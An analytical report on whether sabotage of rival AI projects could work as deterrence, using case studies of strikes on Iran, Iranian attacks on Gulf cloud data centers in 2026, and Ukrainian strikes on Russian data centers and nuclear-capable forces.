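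Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior figures. Trump's stated aims included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and keeping it from getting a nuclear weapon, and he encouraged Iranians to take over their government. Nuclear sites do not appear to have been a main target. An American list of 13 target categories, published on April 6, did not include them.

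Iran dropped the restraint it had shown at Al Udeid. It launched hundreds of missiles and thousands of drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, where it hit energy plants and data centers among other targets. Its attacks on shipping nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf. By April 7 the war had killed 3,636 people in Iran, 1,701 of them civilians. A ceasefire that month and a memorandum signed in June failed to end the fighting, and the two countries were exchanging strikes again in September.

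The restraint shown in June 2025 may only have postponed the new war. The June strikes left the dispute over Iran's nuclear program unsettled and the whereabouts of its highly enriched uranium uncertain, and Trump cited the nuclear danger again when he justified the new war. Iran's mild reply in June may also have made that war more likely by convincing Washington that another attack would bring little retaliation.

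But by February 2026, Iran's government faced unrest at home, and the attackers had much larger aims than wrecking three nuclear sites. Iran's response grew with the attack. It fired 14 missiles, with a warning, after a strike on nuclear facilities, and started a regional war after the attackers killed its leader and urged its people to revolt. This suggests that the earlier limits mattered while they lasted. The February attack looks more like a new decision than uncontrolled escalation from the first attack.

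The Congressional Research Service notes that Iran was negotiating with the United States in both 2025 and early 2026, and that military action ended the talks each time. This is a problem for coercion because Iran now has little reason to believe that giving way will make it safer. Other governments might also conclude that talks offer no protection.

### Do people mind sabotage less than bombs?

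Stuxnet provoked a weaker response than the bombing did, but it also killed nobody and destroyed much less. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment to separate the effect of an attack's method from the effect of the harm it does. They described an attack on the United States to almost 1,100 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and asked how the country should retaliate.

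*Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes a study design with nine scenarios, each an attack on an American power plant. Each scenario combined a method (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with a type of harm (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). If the method did not matter, people should have wanted the same retaliation whenever the harm was the same.

Two researchers reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if a hypothetical cyberattack killed thousands of Americans. Support was 55 percent if the attack was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. The researchers suggested that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, since none has happened. They added that cyberattackers are harder to identify, the deaths may come days later, and there are no bombs to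 cause visceral fear.

If the researchers divided people evenly among the nine scenarios, about 120 read each one, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly nine points. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, who don't decide whether to order airstrikes, and they were reacting to a few written sentences. Even so, 42 percent is a lot of support for bombing another country, and a president who wanted to retaliate for a deadly cyberattack could probably find backing.

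Other surveys suggest that uncertainty about the attacker explains part of the difference. *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) varied the method and scale of an attack, and how soon and how surely Americans learned who was responsible. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale, and the covertness of the attack had the largest effect. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* surveyed 2,025 Americans and found that they were less willing to retaliate when they were less sure who had attacked, though they gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often. Americans might therefore blame China for the sabotage of a leading AI project long before anyone had proof. None of these surveys measured how people in China would react to an American attack.

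### The dilemma of quiet sabotage

A government will order sabotage more readily if the operation is secret, deniable and small. The target may not notice it, may prefer not to admit it, or may not think it worth a war. For those same reasons, the target has little cause to fear that the sabotage will lead to war, so the sabotage lacks most of the shared risk that would make it coercive in Schelling's sense.

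An attacker that claimed responsibility to frighten its rival would give up much of this protection and might also lose the weapon. A state that demonstrates a cyber capability may prompt its rival to repair the weakness it relied on, according to another essay in War on the Rocks. By contrast, a state can test a missile in public and still have the design afterward. Schneider adds that war games have produced no evidence that cyber operations send effective signals, partly because targets have trouble telling which action caused an effect.

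The record of cyber conflict is consistent with this. In *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, the journalist Joseph Marks (2019) describes a study for the Cato Institute in which Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded, "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them."

The dilemma has exceptions. Farrell and Glaser, in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, argue that cyberattacks that leave something to chance may sometimes deter effectively. Healey and Jervis (2020) think cyber capabilities can stabilize a crisis or make it worse, depending on the circumstances. The danger is greatest when the target has nuclear weapons. Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that during a conventional war, such a state could mistake cyber espionage for an attack on its nuclear forces. Malware in a commercial data center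 is less likely to cause this mistake, unless it spreads to military networks.

### Denial without shared risk

Supporters of MAIM can accept all of this and reply that denial can work even if the target does not fear a war. Marks reports that Kreps and Schneider take a similar view of American cyber operations, seeing more promise in disabling an adversary's infrastructure than in trying to scare the adversary out of attacking.

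This reply is sound in principle, but the cases give it little support. Iraq tried harder after the strike on Osirak. Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet and meant to rebuild after June 2025. Syria is the case that best supports the reply, since no evidence has emerged that it built another reactor. But both Syria and Iran went ahead with their nuclear programs even though Israel had shown in 1981 that it would bomb a neighbor's.

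This evidence is biased, however. A government that dropped its plans because it expected an attack would have given Israel nothing to bomb, so it would not be among these cases. They can show that the prospect of destruction failed to stop three determined governments, but not how many others it discouraged.

Repeated attacks could also achieve denial. The United States and Israel have bombed Iran repeatedly, and a series of delays might be enough for MAIM. But each attack would have to stay limited, and the attacker would have to be willing to keep attacking.

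The comparison with Iran is least helpful on escalation risk. Israel and the United States both had nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed its own), while Iran could threaten only conventional retaliation. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of coercion in nuclear crises, argues that conventional attacks succeed under two conditions. The attacker must be able to achieve its military aim without crossing certain escalation thresholds, and it needs a strong nuclear force of its own to retaliate with. The United States could meet the second condition against China, but it is much less clear whether it could destroy enough of China's AI industry without crossing those thresholds.

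China could also threaten the United States in a way that Iran could not. In 2007 Israel was worried enough about Syria's conventional forces that it did not publicly acknowledge its strike there for more than a decade. An American president considering bombing a Chinese data center would have far more to worry about, so Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that the president would do it.

### The four tests applied to the attacks

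Although the raids were quick, the governments they targeted rarely had to make rapid decisions. Iran took two days to answer the American strikes of June 2025. Assad faced no deadline, and Stuxnet did its damage over months. Even the surprise attack of February 2026 followed two months of visible preparation.

The raids on Osirak and al-Kibar each hit a single site. Stuxnet spread to many computers outside Natanz, but its only known physical damage was at that plant. In June 2025 Israel attacked much more widely, but the American part of the operation had clear limits that officials announced at once. The 2026 war had no such limits. After Trump spoke of Iranians taking over their government, Iran's leaders could not tell what would satisfy the attackers.

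Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear forces to put on alert or to lose, and the attackers had little reason to ready theirs. Some of the bombed Iranian sites held uranium, but this created a risk of contamination and theft rather than nuclear war.

Leaders kept control of events through June 2025, although the ceasefire started shakily. They controlled the start of the 2026 war but not its spread or end. On February 27, Vice President JD Vance said there was "no chance" of a long war. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia, joined the fighting on March 2, and the United States and Iran were still trading strikes six months later. Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was reportedly in hiding and sending handwritten orders by courier. A leader so cut off from his forces would be much more dangerous in a state with nuclear weapons.

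## Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf in 2026

On March 1, 2026, one day into the American and Israeli war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware reported that the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing from networks of very large data centers. Iran kept threatening these sites for most of the year and hit some of them again. The attacks hit compute, as MAIM envisages, but Iran carried them out in the middle of a large war and mostly against buildings in third countries.

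### Confirmed attacks and disputed claims

| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit two Amazon sites in the UAE and explode near a third in Bahrain | Amazon confirms the damage, and Iran claims responsibility |
| By March 5 | American and Israeli strikes hit at least two data centers in Tehran | A nonprofit that tracks airstrikes reports them |
| March 11 | A strike hits a Bank Sepah building in Tehran | Iranian media confirm the strike, but sources disagree about what the building was |
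| Early in the war | Iran publishes a list of 29 technology sites it plans to hit | Press accounts of an Iranian statement |
| March 31 | Iran threatens 18 companies | Iran's own statement |
| April 1 | Missiles hit the Bahraini telephone company Batelco, which hosts Amazon equipment | Bahrain confirms a hit |
| April 2 | Iran says it has hit Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain | Dubai denies the Oracle hit, and Amazon lost more capacity in Bahrain that month |
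| April | Iran threatens the Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi | Press reports |
| July 21 | Iran says cruise missiles have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site | Satellite images show heavy damage, but Amazon declines to comment |
| By August 4 | The United States attacks an Iranian data center | One press report, without a date or place |
| October 12 and November 30 | Iran threatens AI sites if anyone attacks it again | Statements by its top security official |

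The first attack is the best documented. Amazon Web Services initially wrote that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire", according to the technology news site 404 Media. It did not blame drones until March 2, nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, according to The Stack. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility, and Iranian sources described an operation against technology linked to the United States, according to Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026). Two direct hits on one company's buildings make it unlikely that the IRGC was taking credit for stray drones.

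American and Israeli strikes also damaged at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them linked to the IRGC, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Vedomosti's *Дата-центры стали новой целью ударов в современных военных конфликтах* (2026). On March 11 another strike hit Bank Sepah, a state bank with historical links to the military. Accounts of the target differ but could describe the same building. Iran's Mehr news agency called it an administrative building, according to the Reuters report in ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center*, which relies on Israeli and Iranian opposition outlets, says the strike hit the bank's data center while the bank was processing military salaries.

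Iran's claims of April 2 are harder to assess. Dubai's government dismissed the report about Oracle as fake news, according to NDTV's *Oracle Office In Dubai Hit In Iran Strikes?*. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College nevertheless treat the damage to Oracle as fact in an essay for the Modern War Institute, as does the trade publication Capacity. Neither source explains why Dubai's denial should be disregarded.

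The Bahrain claim has more support. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* reports that missiles had set fire to Batelco's headquarters the day before. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reports that Bahrain confirmed a hit on the company.

In July the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent, mentions satellite images of extensive damage. But Amazon's Bahrain operation had been offline since April, so the images do not show how much of the damage the July missiles caused.

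CNN also wrote that the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's" data centers, possibly referring to one of the March strikes on Tehran. The Czech news site iDNES.cz repeats the statement, but it was retelling CNN's report, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Fire, water and lost data

AWS groups its data centers into "availability zones" and combines several zones into a region. A customer who keeps copies in more than one zone should be able to carry on if one fails. On March 1, Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. AWS's Bahrain region lost one zone in March and another in April, after which the whole region went offline. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual safeguards failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

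AWS told The National (2026) and other outlets through its status page that the drones had damaged the buildings and cut the power supply, and that water from the fire-suppression systems had caused further damage. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* notes that a power or cooling failure can disable a data center even if its servers are intact.

About 60 AWS services in the region stopped working. Jain (2026), in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield*, reports that people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis, order food or open their banking apps. AWS advised customers to move their work abroad, but laws requiring some data to stay in the country made this harder, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*.

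On September 15 AWS acknowledged that some data was permanently lost. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company could not recover anything stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Engineers were still working on the other two zones. Most customers had already moved, some by restoring backups. AWS also stopped charging customers in the affected regions and had given them $150 million in credits by the end of April, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku*.

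The attacks had mixed results as a form of denial. Iran put Amazon's Bahrain region out of action for at least the rest of the year, which is more than Stuxnet did to Natanz. But most of Amazon's customers could rent similar computing in another country, so Iran destroyed buildings and some data without stopping most of the work that depended on them. The owner of a single huge site for training AI models would have more trouble finding a replacement.

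### What Iran demanded

Iran made its clearest demand on March 31. The IRGC named 18 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and accused them of helping to find and track Iranian leaders for assassination. It said that from 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day, the companies should expect their facilities to be destroyed "in exchange for every assassination", according to TAG24's *Iran unveils list of US tech giants to be targeted*. Ada Derana's *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026) reported that the IRGC also told employees to leave their workplaces and nearby residents to move away.

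This threat was more specific than anything Moscow told Beijing in 1969. Iran named the behavior that had to stop, the penalty and when it would begin. But the American and Israeli governments decided whether to kill Iranian leaders, so Iran had to hope that the companies, or the Gulf states that hosted them, would press Washington.

Iran then made it unclear what would end the attacks. On April 2 the IRGC said it had struck Oracle and Amazon because of "the killing of Iranians", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The same day, Iran's central military command said the latest wave of attacks was a response to strikes on the country's steel industry, according to Channels Television's *Iran Claims Strikes On UAE, Bahrain, Israel* (2026).

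Iranian sources again gave two explanations in July. An Iranian news agency presented the missile attack on Amazon as revenge for an alleged American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). The IRGC said in a message cited by CNN that it had hit Amazon for providing cloud services to American military intelligence.

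Vogt and Kollars call the strikes an "unambiguous threat" of further attacks if Iran did not get what it wanted. Iran did make that threat clear, but it did not make clear how to avoid the attacks, so its targets had little reason to believe that yielding would end the danger. Amazon would apparently still have been a target if Washington had stopped killing Iranian leaders but kept bombing steel plants. Even if Amazon had given up its military contracts, Iran might still have attacked it over Darkhovin.

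Iran's attacks on data centers did not clearly change American policy. A ceasefire came in April, but the deaths and the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz were much stronger reasons to stop fighting than a threat to Intel and Nvidia. If the United States bombed Darkhovin in July, as Iran says, the earlier attacks on Amazon's data centers had not deterred it.

In the autumn Iran turned to deterrence. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, warned on October 12 that Iran would hit American data centers and AI sites across the region if anyone attacked it again, according to *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV. i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reports that Iran's top security official made the same threat to CNN against AI facilities still under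 construction. This demand is easier to meet, because Washington only has to refrain from attacking. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials confirm plans to target US diplomats, officials with attacks* reports that Iranian leaders were also preparing for another American or Israeli strike, so they do not seem to have relied on the threat to prevent one.

Iran threatened AI projects to prevent an enemy from bombing it, and chose them because they were expensive, exposed and important to that enemy. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, want to stop the AI projects themselves.

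### Higher costs without visible concessions

The attacks made it more expensive to build data centers in the Gulf. CNN reports that insurance costs were "ballooning" by August and that some insurers would not accept certain risks. An executive at the insurance broker Marsh said some clients were reconsidering their plans. In March, an analyst quoted by The News International had feared the strikes would jeopardize the Gulf's whole cloud and AI strategy.

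That fear now looks overstated. CNN describes the Gulf governments as still rich and committed to AI, and Vogt and Kollars write that investors have not been fully deterred and that money is flowing to Saudi Arabia and Oman. Amazon's shares fell about 2 percent on the day of its September announcement but were still up about 7 percent for the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Slips 2%*.

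The UAE responded by revising its plans for a major AI data center project to help it survive another attack. The options included spreading the facilities out, putting them underground and making them resistant to blasts, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS said it remained committed to customers in the UAE and Bahrain and was replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE. For Bahrain, it promised only another update in early 2027.

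Hendrycks and Khoja claim that large AI data centers are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and the UAE will test that claim if it builds them there. An insurance executive told CNN that little could be done to harden such buildings against bombs. The plans also resemble the response to air raids on nuclear programs, whose owners made their sites harder to hit instead of giving them up.

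A political concession would be a step such as a Gulf state closing its bases to American aircraft or Amazon ending its work for the Pentagon. In August CNN still listed Amazon as a partner in the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing project, so the company had apparently not given up the work that the IRGC complained about. Gulf rulers may have urged Washington in private to end the war. If they did, the attacks on their refineries and shipping probably influenced them more than the loss of cloud services.

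### Whether the attacks widened the war

Iran was already firing at American bases and Gulf states when its drones reached the Amazon sites. By early April it had launched more than 4,000 missiles and drones at the Gulf states, according to To Vima's *Γιατί το Ιράν στοχοποιεί τα data centers των χωρών του Κόλπου;* (2026). Only a few of these are known to have hit data centers.

Iran usually presented its attacks on data centers as retaliation for something else, such as the killing of its leaders, the strikes on its steel plants or the alleged strike on Darkhovin. The attacks were therefore mostly replies within a war that had other causes. Only CNN's account of an American counterattack on an Iranian data center suggests that such an attack provoked a response. Even if that account is right, hitting one data center in return for another is a limited and deliberate reply, which fits Powell's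 punishment model.

The strike on Bank Sepah comes closest to an exception. Hours later, an Iranian military spokesman said that the enemy was "forcing our hand" and that Iran would now attack banks and economic centers linked to the United States and Israel. The strike gave Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to add a new kind of target. But the spokesman objected to an attack on a bank and did not mention computers. By then, Iran had also been hitting civilian sites in the Gulf for ten days.

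Attacks on oil caused more alarm than attacks on data centers. CNN writes that Iran's fire at refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions inflicted "economic havoc", and Vogt and Kollars note that the world paid most attention to the disruption of energy production. According to The News International, Gulf governments ranked defending data centers below defending oil refineries and desalination plants. This order makes sense, because a bank can often restart from a copy of its data in another country, but a desert city that loses its desalination plant cannot import enough water.

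Attacks on bases also put more pressure on governments than attacks on data centers. A missile that hits a base can kill soldiers and weaken the defense of the whole region, so commanders have to respond quickly. Amazon could deal with much of the damage to its data centers itself by moving customers elsewhere and compensating them.

Ambiguity may also have reduced the pressure to retaliate. AWS at first spoke only of "objects", and Dubai denied that anything had hit Oracle. Dubai's denial may have been true, and the city also had a commercial reason to play down an attack because it depends on foreign business. Still, a government that denies an attack does not have to decide how to avenge it. Assad gained the same advantage in 2007, when Israel stayed silent about its strike on Syria.

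This evidence supports the bounded-attack hypothesis only weakly, because additional strikes in an already intense war may not have the consequences they would have in peacetime. If Iran had bombed Amazon's data centers at a quiet time in 2025, the UAE and the United States would have had to decide whether to go to war over it. In March 2026, they were already under attack or at war.

### Commercial clouds and AI training sites

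Iran hit commercial cloud facilities that served banks, shops and government offices. Nobody has shown that the strikes interrupted the training of an advanced AI model. The Stargate campus, which the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners, would have matched the targets in the MAIM proposal much more closely. Iran threatened the campus in April, but the strikes it later claimed were on other sites.

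The location also made restraint easier. The data centers belonged to an American company, Amazon, but were in the UAE and Bahrain, so Washington could treat the damage mainly as a problem for the company and the host countries. A missile strike on a data center in Virginia would be an attack on the United States itself. Vogt and Kollars expect most American and Chinese data centers to stay within their owners' borders, and think this will protect the facilities from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

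Iran's lack of nuclear weapons limits the comparison here, as it did with the attacks on its nuclear program. Its leaders were also already fighting for the survival of their government, so they could not hope to avoid war by leaving Amazon alone. A leader considering such an attack in peacetime would have far more to lose. The Gulf case is therefore useful evidence of what a few drones can do to a cloud region, but it provides very little evidence of how a nuclear-armed victim would respond.

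### The four tests applied to the Gulf attacks

The drones struck with little warning, but the consequences emerged slowly. AWS took more than a day to publicly name the cause and six months to declare the data lost. The shortest deadline was in the March 31 threat, which gave the companies about a day to evacuate their offices. No government risked losing weapons or the ability to respond by waiting until it knew what had happened.

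Each attack hit only a few buildings, and Iran sometimes told civilians to stay a safe distance away, but the campaign as a whole had no clear limit. Iran began with three Amazon sites, then threatened banks and 29 listed technology sites, and added the 18 companies at the end of March. On July 17 the IRGC warned that it would broaden its attacks again, according to Press TV's *IRGC warns of expanded strikes on US-linked assets* (2026). This left companies unsure which building would be next, but it gave Washington little new reason to fear a general war because the United States was already fighting one with Iran.

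Nuclear forces were hardly involved, and the only nuclear site in the exchange, Darkhovin, was an unfinished power plant. Georgia Tech explains that American service members use AI tools that run on a secure AWS cloud. Iran therefore had some basis for calling Amazon a military supplier, but it is unclear whether the sites Iran hit did any military work.

Iran's leaders did not obviously lose control of these attacks. The IRGC publicly claimed the strikes of March, April and July, so they were probably not accidents or the work of officers acting against orders. The conflicting explanations on April 2 could mean that Iran's commands were coordinating badly after losing so many senior figures, or that each was addressing a different grievance. Either way, the confusion made the attacks less useful for bargaining, and there is no sign that it brought either side closer to expanding the war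 they were already fighting.

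## Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers and on Russian nuclear forces

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has attacked both nuclear forces and data centers in Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Ukrainian drones hit a radar that warns of incoming missiles in May 2024 and bombers that can carry nuclear weapons in June 2025. In October 2026 they hit data centers, two of which housed supercomputers that train Russian AI models. Unlike the Gulf countries that Iran attacked, Russia has nuclear weapons, and its government had to respond to both kinds of attack in the same war and under the same president.

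### Russia strikes first at data centers

A Russian attack damaged an important data center in Kyiv on July 2, 2026, and by September such attacks had become systematic, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. On September 23, drones hit several sites, and about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems. The Russian Defense Ministry claimed responsibility for the strikes on two of the centers, New-Telco and United DC, and said both served Ukraine's military and security agencies. Nobody could verify this independently. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the centers civilian infrastructure that people needed for missile and drone warnings.

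Some companies recovered quickly, including the provider Utels, which reconnected most of its customers within about two hours, according to *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026). But a second strike in two days knocked out Cosmonova's data center on September 26, and two television channels suspended broadcasting that day, according to *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* (Kyiv Independent).

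On September 27 the Russian Defense Ministry mocked Ukrainian soldiers, saying that its drones had forced them into an involuntary "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026).

### The Ukrainian reply

| Date (October 2026) | Target | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | A fire shut down the site, which housed two supercomputers |
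| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules stopped working, but the site had no supercomputer |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | The site shut down completely, and it housed one supercomputer |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | The attack damaged a data center still under construction |
| 18 | VK, an internet company | The extent of the damage is unclear |

Yandex runs a search engine, a taxi service, a cloud business and one of Russia's leading AI models. A Reuters report, *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), called the strike on its data center in Sasovo the first major attack on a Russian data hub since the war began. At first it was unclear what Ukraine had meant to hit, because the data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that Britain has sanctioned for its role in the defense industry (*Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly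 hit in drone attack*, Kyiv Independent). Two more hits on Yandex within three days made it very unlikely that the first was an accident.

After the strike on Sasovo, Yandex's main consumer services kept running, but the Russian Railways website and several other online services had problems, and Yandex's shares fell 3 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The third strike was much more disruptive, affecting payments, deliveries and cloud services across the country (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Internet traffic from Yandex's infrastructure fell to about 6 percent of the previous month's average, according to figures in Digi24's *Kremlinul afirmă că guvernul discută problemele companiei Yandex în urma atacurilor ucrainene*.

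Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is Yandex's main domestic rival in AI. Its Balakovo site, next to a nuclear power plant, was due to receive Russia's biggest supercomputer in 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026). The Ukrainian drone attack on Balakovo killed one person and damaged several residential buildings, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center*. The bank said its systems were working normally, but users reported trouble with its online services, including the AI assistant GigaChat, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*.

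President Volodymyr Zelensky presented the Sasovo strike as a response in kind to Russian attacks, including those on data centers, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). He told reporters, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion." He did not demand that Russia stop developing AI.

### What Yandex lost

Yandex had its key services running again by the end of October and eventually restored 99.99 percent of the files on its Disk storage service, Vedomosti reported on December 2. But the company said it could not recover 2.84 percent of customer data in Yandex Cloud, because the attacks had badly damaged the equipment and the affected customers kept no backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

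In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expected the strikes to set Russian AI back further. Yandex's three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace because of Western sanctions. Yandex later said all three machines had survived and it was moving them to new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026). It did not say when they would be running again. The company has reason to play down its losses, but if its account is right, the strikes only interrupted the machines' work.

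If an attacker trying to deny a rival computing power wrecks a data center but not its chips, it may gain only the time the rival needs to install those chips somewhere else. A much larger cluster would probably take longer to move, because the new site would need far more power and cooling.

### How Moscow responded to the data center strikes

The Kremlin's public response was brief and calm. On October 13 its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the government was discussing Yandex's difficulties and called the company "strong and powerful", according to CNA's *Kremlin says the government is discussing Yandex's problems after Ukrainian strikes*. President Vladimir Putin first mentioned the strikes at a meeting with business leaders, during a discussion of attacks on an online retailer's warehouses. He said that Ukraine had struck first and that Russia had already retaliated against Ukrainian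 data centers. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported his comments in *Путин обвини Украйна, че първа ударила по рафинерии и дейта центрове* and pointed out that Russia had struck data centers first. Neither Peskov nor Putin mentioned nuclear weapons in these remarks.

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers continued. On October 11 Russia's Defense Ministry announced a strike on the TeNet center in Odesa, which it said the Ukrainian military used, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). A week later ballistic missiles destroyed the provider Datagroup's Kyiv data center. A drone had damaged the building in September, and the company moved its services to backup sites, according to Mediasat's *Russian ballistic missiles destroy Datagroup’s Kyiv data center* (2026). Russian shelling damaged another Kyiv center, GigaCenter, on October 20,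 according to UA.News' *A GigaCenter data center in Kyiv was damaged by Russian shelling*.

The change from drones to ballistic missiles is weak evidence of escalation, because Russia had been firing ballistic missiles at Kyiv for years and had begun this campaign before Ukraine attacked Yandex. At home, Putin ordered the owners of private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity and hand it over within a day if the state needs it, according to RBC's *Путин обязал частные дата-центры резервировать 10% мощностей*.

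Each government hit targets similar to the ones it had lost, and neither persuaded the other to stop. The exchange closely fits Powell's punishment model.

Washington's view of these strikes is harder to establish. The Reuters reports on Sasovo and Balakovo mention no American objection, but Reuters published them within hours of the attacks. Two days after the Balakovo strike, Martin wrote that the main danger the episode revealed was that AI's physical infrastructure is easy to attack everywhere. American officials had spoken about Ukraine's earlier attacks in a very different tone.

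### The early-warning radar at Armavir

Russia's early-warning radars detect ballistic missiles in flight. They give the president a few minutes to decide whether to launch his own missiles before the incoming ones hit. On May 23, 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the station near Armavir in southern Russia, which has two large Voronezh-DM radars. Satellite images showed damage to one of the radar buildings, but not how much of the equipment inside had failed. Three days later, a drone flew more than 1,500 kilometers to attack a similar radar near Orsk.

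A Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* that Russia used such radars to watch Ukraine's missiles and drones, but an American official told the newspaper that the sites had played no part in the war. The American added that Russia might believe its ability to deter the United States was under attack. The radars search for objects high above the horizon, so they are probably of little use against low-flying drones, though they might detect some of Ukraine's ballistic missiles.

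The Kremlin did not respond with a nuclear threat. The angriest Russian reaction came from Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former head of the space agency, who blamed Washington and warned that further attacks of this kind could bring down the whole system of strategic security. Russia was holding an exercise with tactical nuclear weapons at the time, but not in reaction to the Armavir attack. The exercise began two days before the attack, and Russia had announced it on May 6 in response to statements by Western leaders.

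The same week the American warning appeared, President Joe Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American weapons at military targets just inside Russia, near Kharkiv. His administration therefore worried about these radars because of what they do, not simply because they were on Russian soil.

### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, carried out Operation Spiderweb on June 1, 2025. It released 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Agents had hidden the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins on the trucks. The drones reached aircraft at four bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

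Most of the targets were Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. Russia had used both types to launch conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine a good military reason to destroy them. Both can also carry nuclear weapons, and the Tu-95 belongs to Russia's strategic nuclear forces. The bombers are a clear case of entanglement, because Ukraine could not weaken Russia's conventional missile campaign without also damaging part of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

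| Source of the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| The SBU | 41 | Not separated from the total |
| American officials, speaking to Reuters | As many as 20 | About 10 |
| Analysts using satellite images | About a dozen destroyed or badly damaged | Included in the same figure |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Satellite images can show a burned-out wreck but often miss a plane with holes in one wing. Russia no longer builds either bomber, so even the lower estimates describe losses it cannot easily replace.

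Russia's Defense Ministry admitted that several aircraft had caught fire and called the operation terrorism. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the next day and agreed to exchange prisoners. On June 4 Putin spoke by phone with President Donald Trump, who wrote afterward that Putin had said very strongly that he would have to respond. Two nights later Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukrainian cities and called the attack a reply to Ukrainian terrorism. The bombardment was heavy but resembled others before and after it.

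Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg told Fox News that risk levels were going "way up" because, after an attack on part of a country's nuclear forces, "you don't know what the other side is going to do." Pauly and McDermott also see the danger in the choice that a provoked leader will make. Kellogg was speaking for the government that had armed Ukraine, but the White House said Ukraine had not told Trump about the operation beforehand.

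### Russia's conditions for nuclear use

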